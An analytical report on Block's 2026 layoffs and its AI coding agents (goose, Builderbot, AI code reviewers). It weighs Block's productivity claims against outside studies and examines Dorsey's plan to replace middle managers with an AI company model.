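The program has three parts. The interface is the desktop app or command line where a person types. The agent runs the main loop. Extensions supply tools for tasks such as searching a Google Drive folder, editing a file or running a command. The extensions follow the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI to data and other software, so a company can write extensions for its own systems.

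Suppose an engineer types that refunds show the wrong currency for Canadian sellers, and asks for a fix. The goose documentation describes a loop that would run roughly like this:

1. Goose sends the request to the model, with a list of the available tools.
2. The model works out a first step and replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text naming a tool and what to do with it. Here it might request a search of the code for every mention of refunds.
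3. Goose runs the search, which the model cannot do itself, and sends back the results.
4. The model reads them and requests another step, perhaps opening a file, changing a line or running a test. This repeats for as long as the task requires.
5. When the model has no more tool calls to make, it writes a reply to the engineer, who can accept the work or ask for changes.

If a command fails, or the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, goose sends the error message back to the model, which can then try something else. Goose also trims the conversation as it grows, deleting old material and using smaller models to write summaries. Goose is free, but the companies that supply the models usually charge by the amount of text processed, so trimming saves money.

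Goose has no AI model of its own. It works with more than 15 model providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *goose*, a page from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project at the Linux Foundation. Whenever one of those companies released a better model, goose could do more without Block changing its code.

Competitors could have much the same tool as Block's goose. Block gave the code away and used the same version internally, adding only its own login and security connections, according to Gradient Flow's *Can a single agent automate 90% of your code fixes*. If Block had an advantage, it was its experience using the tool. Ahuja said in March 2026 that goose had been in production use at the company for about 18 months, as Estrada reported in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026).

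Gradient Flow reports that about 5,000 people at Block used goose every week, including some who were not developers. That is roughly half of Block's workforce before the cuts. But the figure is weak evidence of how much work goose did, because someone who uses it to summarise one document a week counts the same as an engineer who runs it all day.

### What changed in late 2025

Dorsey spent three hours every morning in 2025 trying to get AI tools to do things he thought they couldn't, according to the transcript of his podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey*. He said that for most of that year the models were good at prototypes and "greenfield" projects (new software that doesn't have to fit into older code), and that in December they became able to understand large, old code bases like Block's. He added that made-up answers had mostly stopped being a problem in coding, and that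 programs like goose also matured that month.

Old code matters a lot at Block because Square dates from 2009 and most engineering at an established company is changing existing software. Changing how Square calculates a fee might also affect receipts, refunds and loan repayments. A model that can write a new app but misses one of those connections is of limited use to a payments company.

Owen Jennings, who runs product, operations and customer support at Block, gave a similar account on The a16z Show, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in the episode *What Happens When a Public Company Goes All In on AI* (2026). He described "a binary change" in late November and the first week of December, after which the link between a company's headcount and its output "basically broke".

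Jennings credited Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3, the same two models that Burleigh names. But Ureña-Valdes, the laid-off data analyst, noticed the difference after Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 late in the year, according to the interview that newscontroller reposted. Opus 4.6 can hardly have come out within a week or two of Opus 4.5, so Jennings may have named the models he was using when he spoke.

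A sudden change is plausible because a long task takes many turns of the loop, so a small improvement at each step can turn a tool that usually fails at long jobs into one that usually succeeds. As an invented example, suppose a job has 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36% of such jobs. At 99.5% it will finish about 78%.

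But Block had little time to check. The announcement came only about twelve weeks after the first week of December, and that period included the holidays. Dorsey did not say whether his team's experiments over the break had used Block's own code, where he thought the models had improved most.

### The evidence Block offered

During Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* on 26 February, Ahuja told investors that "production code shipped per engineer", meaning code that goes into the software customers use, had risen more than 40% since September. She also said that small teams using AI agents had finished engineering work in a fraction of the time it would once have taken.

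The 40% gain was measured over a period that includes about three months before the change Dorsey and Jennings described. Ahuja gave only the total, so it isn't clear when the gain came. If nearly all of it came after November, output was rising fast and engineers would soon be able to do more than the figure suggested. If it came evenly, December was less of a turning point than Dorsey and Jennings remembered. Some of the gain might also have come from dismissing weaker engineers, since Block was removing people through performance reviews that winter.

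As an example, she said in early March that Block had built a risk underwriting model, software that estimates how likely borrowers are to repay, in a fraction of the quarter it previously took. Block (2026), summarising a talk she gave at a Morgan Stanley conference, says the model was for a buy-now-pay-later product and took two days. A quarter has a little over 60 working days, so the work went about 30 times faster.

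That is impressive, but it is a single case chosen by the company. Neither account gives the number of people who worked on the model before and after, or makes clear whether the two days included testing and approval. A lender also has to wait for repayments before it knows whether an underwriting model works. If the checks still took weeks, Block had saved time only on building the model.

Ahuja told investors that some automation projects were "nearly fully rolled out" while others were "earlier in their maturity". She did not say which were which, so investors could not compare each department's progress on automation with the number of people leaving it.

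She also acknowledged to Estrada that the remaining employees would have to take on more work in the near term. This is probably the clearest admission that the tools were not yet doing everything the departing employees had done.

### Would 40% more code cover the cut?

If each engineer now produces 1.4 times as much as before, about 71 engineers can do the work that 100 did, because 100 divided by 1.4 is about 71. Block could therefore have kept its output steady with about 29% fewer engineers. A 41% cut leaves 59 of every 100, and to match the earlier output each of them must produce 100 divided by 59, or about 1.7 times as much as before.

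If a company cuts a share c of its staff and needs output to grow by g, the people who stay must each produce (1 + g) / (1 − c) times as much as before. The table gives the result for several cuts. Its last column assumes output must grow by 18%, the rate at which Block expected gross profit to grow in 2026.

| Share of staff cut | Output needed per person, if total output stays the same | Output needed per person, if total output grows 18% |
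|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 41% | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, since gross profit from lending can grow without a matching amount of extra work. But those in the 41% row are probably too low for engineers. Jennings told The a16z Show that the cuts were "way larger on the development side" and very small in areas such as outbound sales, though he gave no percentages. If Block cut half of its engineers, the rest would have to produce twice as much to keep total output the same.

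All of this assumes that shipped code measures useful output, which is doubtful. More code can mean more features, but it can also mean longer code for the same feature, or repairs to something released too early. A count of code also misses most of the work engineers do in planning, reviewing each other's work and dealing with outages. The figure does at least exclude abandoned drafts, because it covers only code that reached production.

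Most of the calculation also concerns engineers, but Block cut people in many other jobs too. Even if engineers had made up half of the workforce, 29% of them would have been only about 1,500 people, and Block cut at least 4,200. Explaining the rest of the cut requires larger gains among engineers than Ahuja had reported, similar gains in other jobs, or some reason other than AI, such as earlier over-hiring.

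Jennings made a much bigger claim for the tools, saying that one or two engineers, or an engineer and a designer, could be "10, 20, 100x more productive". This can be true of some people even if the average gain is 40%. If about one engineer in 22 shipped ten times as much code and nobody else improved, the average would rise by 40%. The average is more useful for deciding how many people a company needs.

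Block's leaders seem to have planned for more than the average. Jennings said that, in designing the new company, they knew a squad of three might work on a feature instead of a team of 14, which would mean each person doing the work of almost five. He said they had based the organisation on what the tools could do at the time "and what we expect to happen in the coming months and quarters", so part of the cut rested on a forecast about AI. That forecast was reasonable, given how quickly the models had improved, but the 40% figure could not have justified that part of the cut even if it had measured output perfectly.

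Jennings also expected the cut itself to raise productivity. He called it "a massive forcing function", because four people responsible for a product that once had 15 would have to run many copies of goose at once. Employees who had been slow to adopt the tools would now have to use them. That could work where the tools were good enough, but it implies that many people at Block had not been using them fully before February.

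Dorsey's estimate of the tools was more modest than Jennings's. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he said they could build about 80% of what Block needed, with the last 20% depending on people's creativity, taste and judgement. The effect on staffing depends on how long that last part takes. If the tools need no supervision for the rest, one person can do the work of five when the last part takes a fifth of the time the whole job used to take, but only the work of two when it takes half the time because it is the hardest part.

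He would probably object to the whole calculation. "I don't think this is a productivity thing," he said of AI, arguing that companies should change their structure instead of giving everyone a faster assistant. He expected large savings from no longer needing layers of managers to pass information up and down. Code per engineer would not measure those savings, but in February Block had only begun that change and had no results from it.

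### Support, risk and compliance

For work outside engineering, Block mostly described how it used its AI tools and gave few measurements. Ahuja said at the Morgan Stanley conference that finance, legal and design teams also used goose to automate their work. Jennings gave more detail in his interview, published on 1 April, but he did not always separate what the tools could do in February from what they could do by the time of the interview.

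He said chatbots and AI phone systems were handling a majority of customer support inquiries. He added that this was "not new", so it cannot have depended entirely on the models of late 2025. Those inquiries were probably not most of the work, because software tends to handle the simple questions first and leave people with the slow ones, such as a disputed payment or a locked account.

Block also had an internal system called G2, which any employee could use to automate what Jennings called a "deterministic workflow", a task that follows fixed rules. Large technology companies employ many people to work through queues of cases, and he said AI was completely taking over a lot of this work. He thought AI agents would generally make better decisions than humans in risk and compliance operations. But he said it was critical for the time being to keep a human in the loop, a requirement he associated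 with regulators and business partners.

Jennings said Block "basically did not touch" its compliance team or the team that builds compliance technology, explaining that "even if the tools are there, let's not take any risks". This was sensible for a company that moves other people's money. It also means that Block did not rely on the tools to replace staff where it thought mistakes would be least acceptable, which suggests that its leaders had limited confidence in them.

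### What staff said about the tools

Two of the people who lost their jobs said the tools could do a lot of their work. One, a machine learning engineer identified only as Kenji, built systems to detect fraud automatically. Tangermann reports that Kenji told Business Insider he had looked around at some point and realised, "I'm not doing that much of the work anymore". He said a tool could more or less continue a task alone after seeing it done once or twice.

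Kenji had thought he might become redundant, but not so soon. He was shocked for about 30 seconds when he read the announcement, then felt he understood it. He said that by using the tools as heavily as Block encouraged, employees had been "laying the foundations for our own replacement".

Ureña-Valdes found every step of his analysis faster with AI and used the tools as much as he could every day. He also said Dorsey "was constantly pushing us to use it". The two former employees had no obvious reason to defend the company that had just dismissed them, which makes their accounts more persuasive than an executive's. But both worked with data and code, where the tools were strongest, so their experience is a poor guide to what AI could do for a support agent or a designer.

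Some former employees were not convinced. Aaron Zamost, who used to run communications at Square, argued in his essay that nobody knew whether AI could do the work of the people leaving, "not even Block itself". He accepted that some coding tools had improved enough to be a "real game-changer". But he worried that Dorsey, like many engineers who become executives, sees the world largely as an engineer and might assume that AI could do for everything else what it had done for programming. Block cut programmers more heavily than most other staff, so this objection is weaker than it would be if the company had cut every department equally.

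Jason Karsh, another former employee, wrote on X that "this isn't an AI story" and blamed organisational bloat. Ahuja rejected that explanation when Estrada raised it, saying the cut was about giving teams powerful tools to work more efficiently.

Jennings replied to the same doubt by pointing to the depth of the cuts in development. He argued that a company would not cut so deeply there unless a new technology had fundamentally changed how it built things, and said that at Block, "we're not writing code by hand anymore". His argument is good evidence that Block's leaders believed in the tools, since they were risking the products the company depends on. It doesn't establish that they had correctly judged how many engineers Block needed, because they had seen the newest models at work for only about three months.

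## How has AI changed software engineers' work since?

Block says that by mid-April 2026, seven weeks after the job cuts, its engineers were each making more than 2.5 times as many changes to its products as in January, on average. That is far more than the 40% gain it had cited when it made the cuts. If the number of changes is a good measure of useful work, the increase more than makes up for the engineers who left. Studies of developers elsewhere have mostly found smaller gains, and data from thousands of software teams show the work of checking code growing faster than the gains from writing it.

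### From a request to a finished change

Most coding tools work well in a single code repository. Block has hundreds of millions of lines of code spread across hundreds of services, and it wrote in *Block rolls out Builderbot* (2026) that no such tool could work across all of it. So it built Builderbot, which runs on top of goose and coordinates several AI agents at once.

In the earlier example, where refunds show the wrong currency for Canadian sellers, anyone at Block can mention Builderbot in a Slack conversation and describe the problem in a sentence or two. Builderbot can also pick up the job from the programs teams use to list outstanding work. It searches the code, plans a fix and starts writing it, while colleagues watch in the same conversation and correct it. It works on a separate copy of the code, so nothing changes for customers yet. When the fix is ready, Builderbot opens a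 pull request, which is a formal proposal to merge the change into the main code. It then revises its work based on the results of automated tests.

Other AI agents then review the change, as Joah Gerstenberg described in *Protecting Our Systems with Intelligence*, an April post on Block's engineering blog. Each check has its own agent, which loads only the instructions it needs. One might look for breaches of the card industry's security rules in the payments code, and another for weaknesses in the login code. The agents work in parallel, and the system combines their findings into one report. Engineers can run the same review on their own computers before they submit anything. Another process reads past incidents and company messages and proposes new checks, which people have to approve.

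A person still makes the final decision to put a change into production, though some accounts leave this out. Quimby wrote in *Block Just Cut 40% of Its Engineers. BuilderBot Writes the Code Now* that Builderbot merges changes autonomously, and Block's June announcement also describes it as "merging" about 1,500 a week. Both can be true if a person approves the change and Builderbot then merges it.

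It is less clear how much thought goes into the approval, because Block has not published how long its reviewers take or how often they refuse a change. Gerstenberg wrote that people provide "the final stamp of approval rather than the initial analysis". ZenML's *Agentic Code Reviewers as System Protectors* (2026), a commentary from a company that sells tools for running AI systems, warns that people tend to trust sophisticated automation too much, so reviewers may approve whatever the agents pass. Block has the staff to prevent this. Spending ten minutes on each of Builderbot's 1,500 weekly changes would take 250 hours, or about six engineers working full time.

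### Block's figures from April to August

Most of the figures in the table come from the letter Block sent to shareholders on 7 May. The June figure is from Dorsey's next letter, which the business news site Pulse 2.0 quotes. Jennings gave the last two figures on Block's second-quarter earnings call in August 2026. An incident is a fault, such as an outage, that engineers have to deal with.

| Period | Measure | Block's figure |
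|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | Rate of incidents after a production code change | Down over 70% from a year earlier |
| Early April | Production code changes made almost without people | 15% |
| Early April | Production code change requests reviewed by AI | Over 90% |
| Mid-April | Production code changes per engineer | Over 2.5 times January's |
| June | Production code changes that AI agents helped write and review | Nearly all |
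| First half of 2026 | New features shipped by Square | 130, over three times as many as a year earlier |
| August | Production code changes per engineer | Up 150% since the start of the year |

The April and August figures for changes per engineer are the same, because a 150% rise takes 100 to 250. Either the average stopped rising after mid-April or Jennings was repeating a number nearly four months old. The same uncertainty applies to the June announcement, in which Block put Builderbot's share of changes at about 15% and its activity at over 200,000 operations a day, the same figures it gave in early April.

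A real standstill would be surprising, since AI models kept improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Opus 4.6 is one of the two models Jennings had credited with changing how Block worked. The pilot covered only one research task, but a gain of that size should show up in Block's count if better models still lead to more changes.

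Most of the increase by April came from people working with AI tools, not from Builderbot working alone. Block counted 2.5 changes in April for every one an engineer made in January. If that count includes Builderbot's changes, Builderbot made about 0.4 of the 2.5 and people made the other 2.1, which is still more than double their January output.

### Did engineers really produce 2.5 times as much?

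An average can rise because the people below it leave. If 100 engineers make 100 changes a week between them and the company dismisses 50 who made none, the average doubles from one to two, though nobody is working faster. In practice, the people who leave did some work, so the effect is smaller unless the others take it over.

Even the extreme case cannot account for Block's figure, because the average would reach 2.5 with the total still at 100 only if the company dismissed 60 of the 100 engineers. Jennings said the cuts fell more heavily on developers than on other staff, but nothing Block has published indicates that it cut 60% of them. If it cut 41%, the same proportion as in the whole company, the total number of changes rose by about 48%. If it cut half, the total rose by 25%. So the company was very probably making more changes in April than in January, with far fewer engineers.

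The number of code changes can rise without more work getting done, because a one-line correction counts as much as a new product and an engineer can divide the same work into more pieces. AI tools reduce the effort each change takes, which may encourage engineers to submit smaller ones.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The project page for *Fowlcon*, a code review tool that Block published, describes AI agents "flooding review queues" with pull requests that are both larger and more frequent. One session with an agent can produce a change that touches hundreds of files. But size is not a good measure of value either, since many of those files may contain the same mechanical edit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, classes a similar count from Anthropic, merged pull requests per engineer per day, as a measure of output volume and not of productivity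 in the strict sense. Block's figure is also a measure of volume, so it doesn't show how much more productive engineers have become.

The 130 new Square features are more persuasive because they reach customers. Brad Axen, Block's head of AI capabilities, said in the June announcement that engineers took a list of features sellers had been waiting on for months and shipped them in days. But Block hasn't said what it counts as a feature, and about a third of the half-year came before the job cuts.

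Incidents are the best check on whether the extra speed did damage, and Block's incident rate fell, but much of the fall came before the cuts. The rate in the first quarter of 2026 was over 70% lower than a year earlier and over 40% lower than in the previous quarter, which implies that it had already roughly halved by the end of 2025. The cuts also came only five weeks before the first quarter ended. Dorsey credited a broader effort on reliability as well as AI, and reported that the rate continued to improve in the two months after the cuts.

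The rate also depends on the number of changes. If engineers split one change into two and the same fault occurs, the rate halves but customers notice no difference. Customers are affected by the total number of incidents, which Block has not published. If total changes rose by 25% to 48% while the rate fell by 40%, the number of incidents would have fallen by roughly 11% to 25%. That would still be a good result for a company that had just lost so many of the people who knew its systems.

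Nobody outside Block has checked these figures. Outside researchers from METR did something similar at Anthropic, where they had access to internal data and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's work (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers must also take much of that assessment on trust.

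### What controlled studies have found

Much of the public argument about AI and programming goes back to a METR trial from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI. The trial was a reasonable test of early-2025 tools used by experts, but those tools were much weaker than the agents Block's engineers use now.

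From August 2025, METR tried to repeat an earlier study with more developers and newer tools. Returning developers finished their tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, according to METR (2026). An 18% reduction means developers could do about 1.2 times as much work in the same hours. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect, and at the most favourable end of the range the returning developers would have done about 1.6 times as much work.

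These numbers are probably too low. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that more and more developers were declining to join METR's trial because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from the tools have the strongest reason to refuse, so the trial lost the cases where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. The researchers thought AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but called their data very weak evidence of how much.

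*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. The estimate for the developer who gained most was 25%, far below the tenfold or hundredfold gains Jennings described for some engineers, although he was talking about later models.

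Larger experiments had found moderate gains with an older kind of tool, GitHub Copilot, which originally suggested the next few lines as a developer typed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises three field experiments covering 4,867 developers, who completed 26% more tasks with AI assistance. Less experienced developers gained more. That may partly explain why METR's first trial came out so differently, since its participants already knew their code extremely well and had less to learn from a suggestion.

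People's estimates of their own gains are higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubted that the effect was so large. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew from earlier studies how badly people judge their own gains.

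Counts of finished code show even larger increases. *Big Tech Engineering Performance Rose 150% Per Developer Over 18 Months*, a September 2026 press release from Navigara, is based on scores for 137,592 code changes in the public projects of six organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Block reported the same 150% increase in about three and a half months. Navigara sells measurements of engineering performance, so it has an interest in the subject, and public projects may not resemble the private code that makes up most of these companies' work.

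The trials and the counts differ partly because they measure different things. A trial measures how long one task takes. But an engineer can now run several agents on different tasks at once, and METR acknowledged that its timings were unreliable for people who did. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and an hour and a half with an agent. An engineer running three agents at once finishes three tasks in an hour and a half, twice as many as by hand, even though each task takes longer.

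Block's engineers were working in roughly this way by the spring, so the true gain there was probably larger than METR's trials suggest. It was probably smaller than 2.5 times, because a count of changes includes changes that nobody needed. The 1.7 times needed to make up for a 41% cut now looks plausible, though it did not in February.

### More code to check

Osmani points out in *Agentic Code Review* that, until recently, reviewers kept up without anyone planning for it because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can change hundreds of files in one session, and a person may need hours to read it all carefully.

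*Vibe Coding* reports May 2026 figures from Faros AI, a company that collects records from software teams' tools. The figures cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains.

Block reported the opposite for incidents. Its AI reviewers, which check nearly every change before a person sees it, may explain some of the difference, as may the company's longer-running work on reliability. Block also chose which figures to publish, whereas a panel of 4,000 teams includes teams with poor results.

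Other companies also use AI to review code. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, assigns up to seven specialised AI reviewers to each proposed change, and another agent removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs accurately and blocks dangerous changes, though this too is a company's account of its own tool. AI review leaves people with less to read, but an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

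### What engineers spend their time on

Software engineers have always spent most of their time on work other than writing code. Dubach cites monitoring data from 250,000 developers, whose median coding time was 52 minutes a day, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. If AI had made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, a developer would have done only about 12% more work. Gains as large as Block's therefore require the tools to take over other tasks too, such as finding the right place in the code, running tests and responding to the results, all of which Builderbot does.

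In a survey reported in *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82% of developers said AI tools had made them more productive. 57% said they now spent less time coding, while about 15% said they spent more. The study's logs of developers' activity show that AI users wrote more code than non-users, so spending less time coding did not necessarily mean writing less code.

At Block, engineers now decide what to build, describe it to an agent, correct the plan and judge the result. Axen said that Builderbot did the "scaffolding and the repetitive work" on the overdue Square features while engineers made the decisions that shaped the product. Engineers also write material for the agents, which Gerstenberg said includes files that sit beside the code and explain how each part of the system works, along with hundreds of reusable sets of instructions. Engineers used to pick up some of this knowledge from colleagues,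 and Block has good reason to write it down after losing so many of them.

### Fewer engineers or more software?

Block used the gain partly to build more software, but mostly to employ fewer engineers. If it cut between 41% and 50% of its engineers while changes per engineer rose to 2.5 times the earlier level, its total changes rose by only 25% to 48%. The total would have risen by 150% if Block had kept everyone and achieved the same gain per engineer.

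Block did have more to build, including the features that sellers had been waiting for. But if a company builds the most valuable features first, each new one is worth less than the one before, and someone has to test, sell and support it. Block decided it would rather have the savings. Its spending on product development, which includes the engineers, was 17% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Block’s AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results*. In the third quarter it was 11% lower, at $636 million, according to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026).

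Those falls are much smaller than the cut in staff. The cost of AI may explain part of the difference. Ahuja told investors in August that Block's AI budgets were "going up", and that it was trying to limit the bill by sending easier work to cheaper models. She added that most office work no longer needed the most advanced models. Higher pay for the engineers who stayed could explain some of the rest, but Block has not broken the figure down.

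The evidence on how AI affects junior engineers is mixed. In the Copilot experiments, less experienced developers gained most from AI, which should make them better value to an employer. But those tools helped beginners write code, whereas Builderbot can take a small, well-described task from a team's list, the kind companies have traditionally given beginners, and do nearly all of it. Beginners also learned how a system fitted together by reading their colleagues' changes and having senior engineers read theirs, and Osmani notes that teams absorbed this knowledge without anyone planning it. An employer that gives the small tasks to agents saves a junior salary now, but will later need experienced engineers to approve the agents' work and will have trained fewer of them.

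## How did Dorsey mean to run Block with fewer people and managers?

Besides speeding up coding, Dorsey wanted to remove Block's middle managers, because he thought they existed largely to pass information up and down the company and that AI could now do this. He set out the plan on 31 March 2026, nearly five weeks after announcing the job cuts, in an essay with Roelof Botha, a Sequoia Capital partner who sits on Block's board. By December, Block had released some of the software the plan needed and had begun offering it to other companies, but the company had not yet shown that it could run without middle managers.

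### Why companies have layers

In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha trace the layers of a modern company back to the Roman army. Eight soldiers who shared a tent had one leader. Ten tents made a century of 80 men, six centuries made a cohort, and ten cohorts made a legion of roughly 5,000. At every level, a commander collected reports from below and passed decisions down. They argue that the army needed so many levels because one person can manage only about three to eight others well.

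That limit creates a trade-off. A manager with fewer people can follow each one's work more closely, but the company then needs more layers of management, and information takes longer to pass through them.

Dorsey and Botha describe 2,000 years of attempts to get round this problem. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers created a General Staff, whose officers planned and coordinated instead of fighting. The essay treats them as the first middle managers. Army engineers later took military organisation to the American railroads, where trains were colliding and killing people. In the mid-1850s Daniel McCallum of the New York and Erie Railroad drew the first organisational chart, for a rail system more than 500 miles long. Later companies kept the layers but rearranged them, for example by having staff answer to both a specialist department and a business unit.

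The essay's history doesn't quite establish that management layers exist only to move information, because in its account each Roman commander also "held defined authority". *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, Torniai's admiring but critical response, describes Dorsey's target as hierarchy itself, "or at least the information-routing function it has always served". Even if AI took over that function, a company could still need people with the authority to settle arguments.

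### A model built from recorded work

The plan depends on what Dorsey and Botha call a company world model, an AI system that tracks what everyone is building, what is holding them up and where money and people are going.

Suppose a team working on a new Square loan can't finish until another team changes the software that collects repayments. In an ordinary company, an engineer tells their manager, who raises it with the other team's manager, and the answer comes back through both managers. Under Dorsey's plan, the AI would already have read both teams' messages, code and plans. The engineer could ask it when the change would be ready, and it could alert both teams to the delay.

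Remote work is important to the plan because Block's employees, who mostly work apart, leave a record of nearly everything they do that software can read. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, Dorsey listed Slack messages, emails, code changes, Google documents and recorded meetings. In an office, people settle many of the same things by talking in person, without leaving a record. Dorsey wanted everyone at Block to be able to ask the model questions, including board members, who could then spend their quarterly meetings on larger decisions instead of slides.

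Botha said on the podcast that such a system would be "just ground truth", free of office politics, which seems too optimistic. Test results are hard to make look better than they are, but a message saying a project is on schedule is only as reliable as the person who wrote it. Employees who know that an AI may summarise their messages for the chief executive also have a reason to write more cautiously or to phone instead.

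A second model would cover customers, using their payments, savings and loans. If a restaurant's cash usually ran short at a certain time of year, the AI could put together a loan, fit the repayments to the restaurant's sales and offer it before the owner looked for one. If Block lacked something the AI needed to solve a customer's problem, it would go on the list of things to build, so product managers would no longer have to guess what customers wanted.

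Payments are good evidence of what people do, but often not of why they do it. A fall in a restaurant's card sales could result from a quiet season, a broken oven or a new competitor, and a loan would help with only some of these. Dorsey acknowledged on the podcast that getting either model to make predictions was "still right now very much a research bet".

### Three roles and fewer layers

Block planned to reduce its jobs to three roles:

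- **Individual contributors** build or operate something themselves. They include engineers, designers and salespeople, and Dorsey expected them to be the largest group.
- **Directly responsible individuals** own a problem and its outcome. One might spend 90 days on why a certain group of sellers keeps leaving Square, with authority to draw people from several teams.
- **Player-coaches** replace traditional managers. They still write code or design products, but they also help the people around them get better at their work.

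For now, individual contributors report to player-coaches. Dorsey thought coaching would eventually become an assignment, so that a coach would help someone improve without being their boss.

The small teams Jennings described would also get a budget for AI. A team of four might get $2,000, according to Chiang's *面對與 AI 共存*, a blogger's notes on the Jennings interview.

Dorsey said in the spring that there were probably at most five people between him and anyone else at Block. He wanted two or three by the end of 2026, and ideally none, with all 6,000 employees reporting to him. The table shows how many people each manager would oversee in a company of that size if every manager had the same number.

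| Managers between Dorsey and the most distant employee | People reporting to each manager |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 4 |
| 3 | 8 or 9 |
| 2 | about 18 |
| 1 | about 77 |
| 0 | 6,000 |

Three layers would therefore need almost no new technology, since eight or nine people per manager is barely above the range that Dorsey and Botha give for the Roman army. Two layers would be a much harder test. With one or none, managers could not work in anything like the usual way.

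The job cuts seem to have done little to flatten the company. Dorsey said Block had capped its layers at "me plus four" before the cuts, which is close to the depth he described afterward. Other companies had already been removing middle managers for years, as Munis (2026) noted in Fortune, but Dorsey expected middle management to disappear altogether.

### Buzz

On 21 July, Block released Buzz, a free, open-source workspace with chat channels, voice calls, code storage and automated workflows. Dorsey said Block built it to reduce its dependence on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees*.

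AI agents join Buzz as members, each with its own name and permissions. They can post messages, review code and start approved tasks in the same channels as human members. Teams can use agents built on any company's AI model, as Block's *Introducing Buzz* (2026) explains.

Buzz runs on Nostr, an open protocol also used for social networking. Each member, human or agent, signs messages with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who sent them. Because the keys belong to the member and not to the platform, an agent can keep its identity and history when it moves to another system that uses Nostr.

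Block's *Open Source* page describes a single log in which Buzz records every message, code change, approval and workflow step. These records are very close to the raw material Dorsey wanted for the company model. When a company's discussions are in Slack and its code is in GitHub, an AI has to combine records from two systems that other companies control. In Buzz, an AI could follow a customer complaint through the discussion, the fix and the approval in one place.

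### Builderlab and Block's new interest

In November 2026, Block launched Builderlab, which builds on Buzz and offers Block's internal tools to other businesses. According to 商傳媒, Dorsey told the launch audience in San Francisco that Block had built the tools because it needed them and opened them up because the opportunity was far larger than Block. The software is free, but Block charges to run it for customers. Paul Gillin, an editor who covered the event, thought Block said little about its commercial plans (Faye, 2026, *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*).

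Block had been preparing to charge for its AI tools since at least the summer. In his August letter to shareholders, Dorsey listed subscriptions, software bundles and products for large companies among the possible ways to do so, Payments Dive reported. In early November, Jennings said Block would first earn revenue directly from the tools in the fourth quarter, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). Block forecast about $3.3 billion in gross profit for that quarter, so the first sales were unlikely to make much difference to its results.

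Block's commercial interest in Builderlab affects how much weight to give Dorsey's claims. Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey was telling investors in August that other businesses could copy Block's reorganisation. A company that believes him is more likely to become a Builderlab customer. This interest can't explain what he said in February, when Block was giving goose away and had no such business. But his later statements about how well the method works are partly sales material, and outsiders have few independent figures to check them against.

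### Can a company do without middle managers?

Dorsey and Botha bring up three other companies that tried something similar without much success. Spotify, which organised its staff into small teams that each combined several disciplines, returned to more conventional management as it grew. Zappos, an online shoe shop, abolished management titles and lost many employees. The games company Valve found it hard to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people.

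Brian Halligan, the podcast's host, described removing the organisational chart and job titles at HubSpot about four years after he started the software company. "Everyone lost their mind," he said, and after about nine months he gave in and brought them back.

Dorsey and Botha answer that these companies had no substitute for the information that managers carried, and that AI now provides one. This is plausible for Valve, where the trouble came with size. It is less convincing for HubSpot, where Halligan remembered that people simply disliked the change. Job titles also show employees how they are progressing and help them find their next job, and better information doesn't replace that. Dorsey could point to one success at Square, which dropped conventional titles about a year after it started and never brought them back, though it kept its managers.

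Conflicts over people and money are a harder problem. Suppose one person is responsible for reducing fraud and another for speeding up loans, and both want the same three engineers this month. Under the essay's plan, each has full authority to draw on other teams. In a hierarchy, their shared boss would choose. An AI could show them what the engineers were already doing, but someone would still have to decide which problem mattered more. With few managers left, many of these disputes would reach Dorsey or his senior team, and the essay doesn't explain how they would handle so many.

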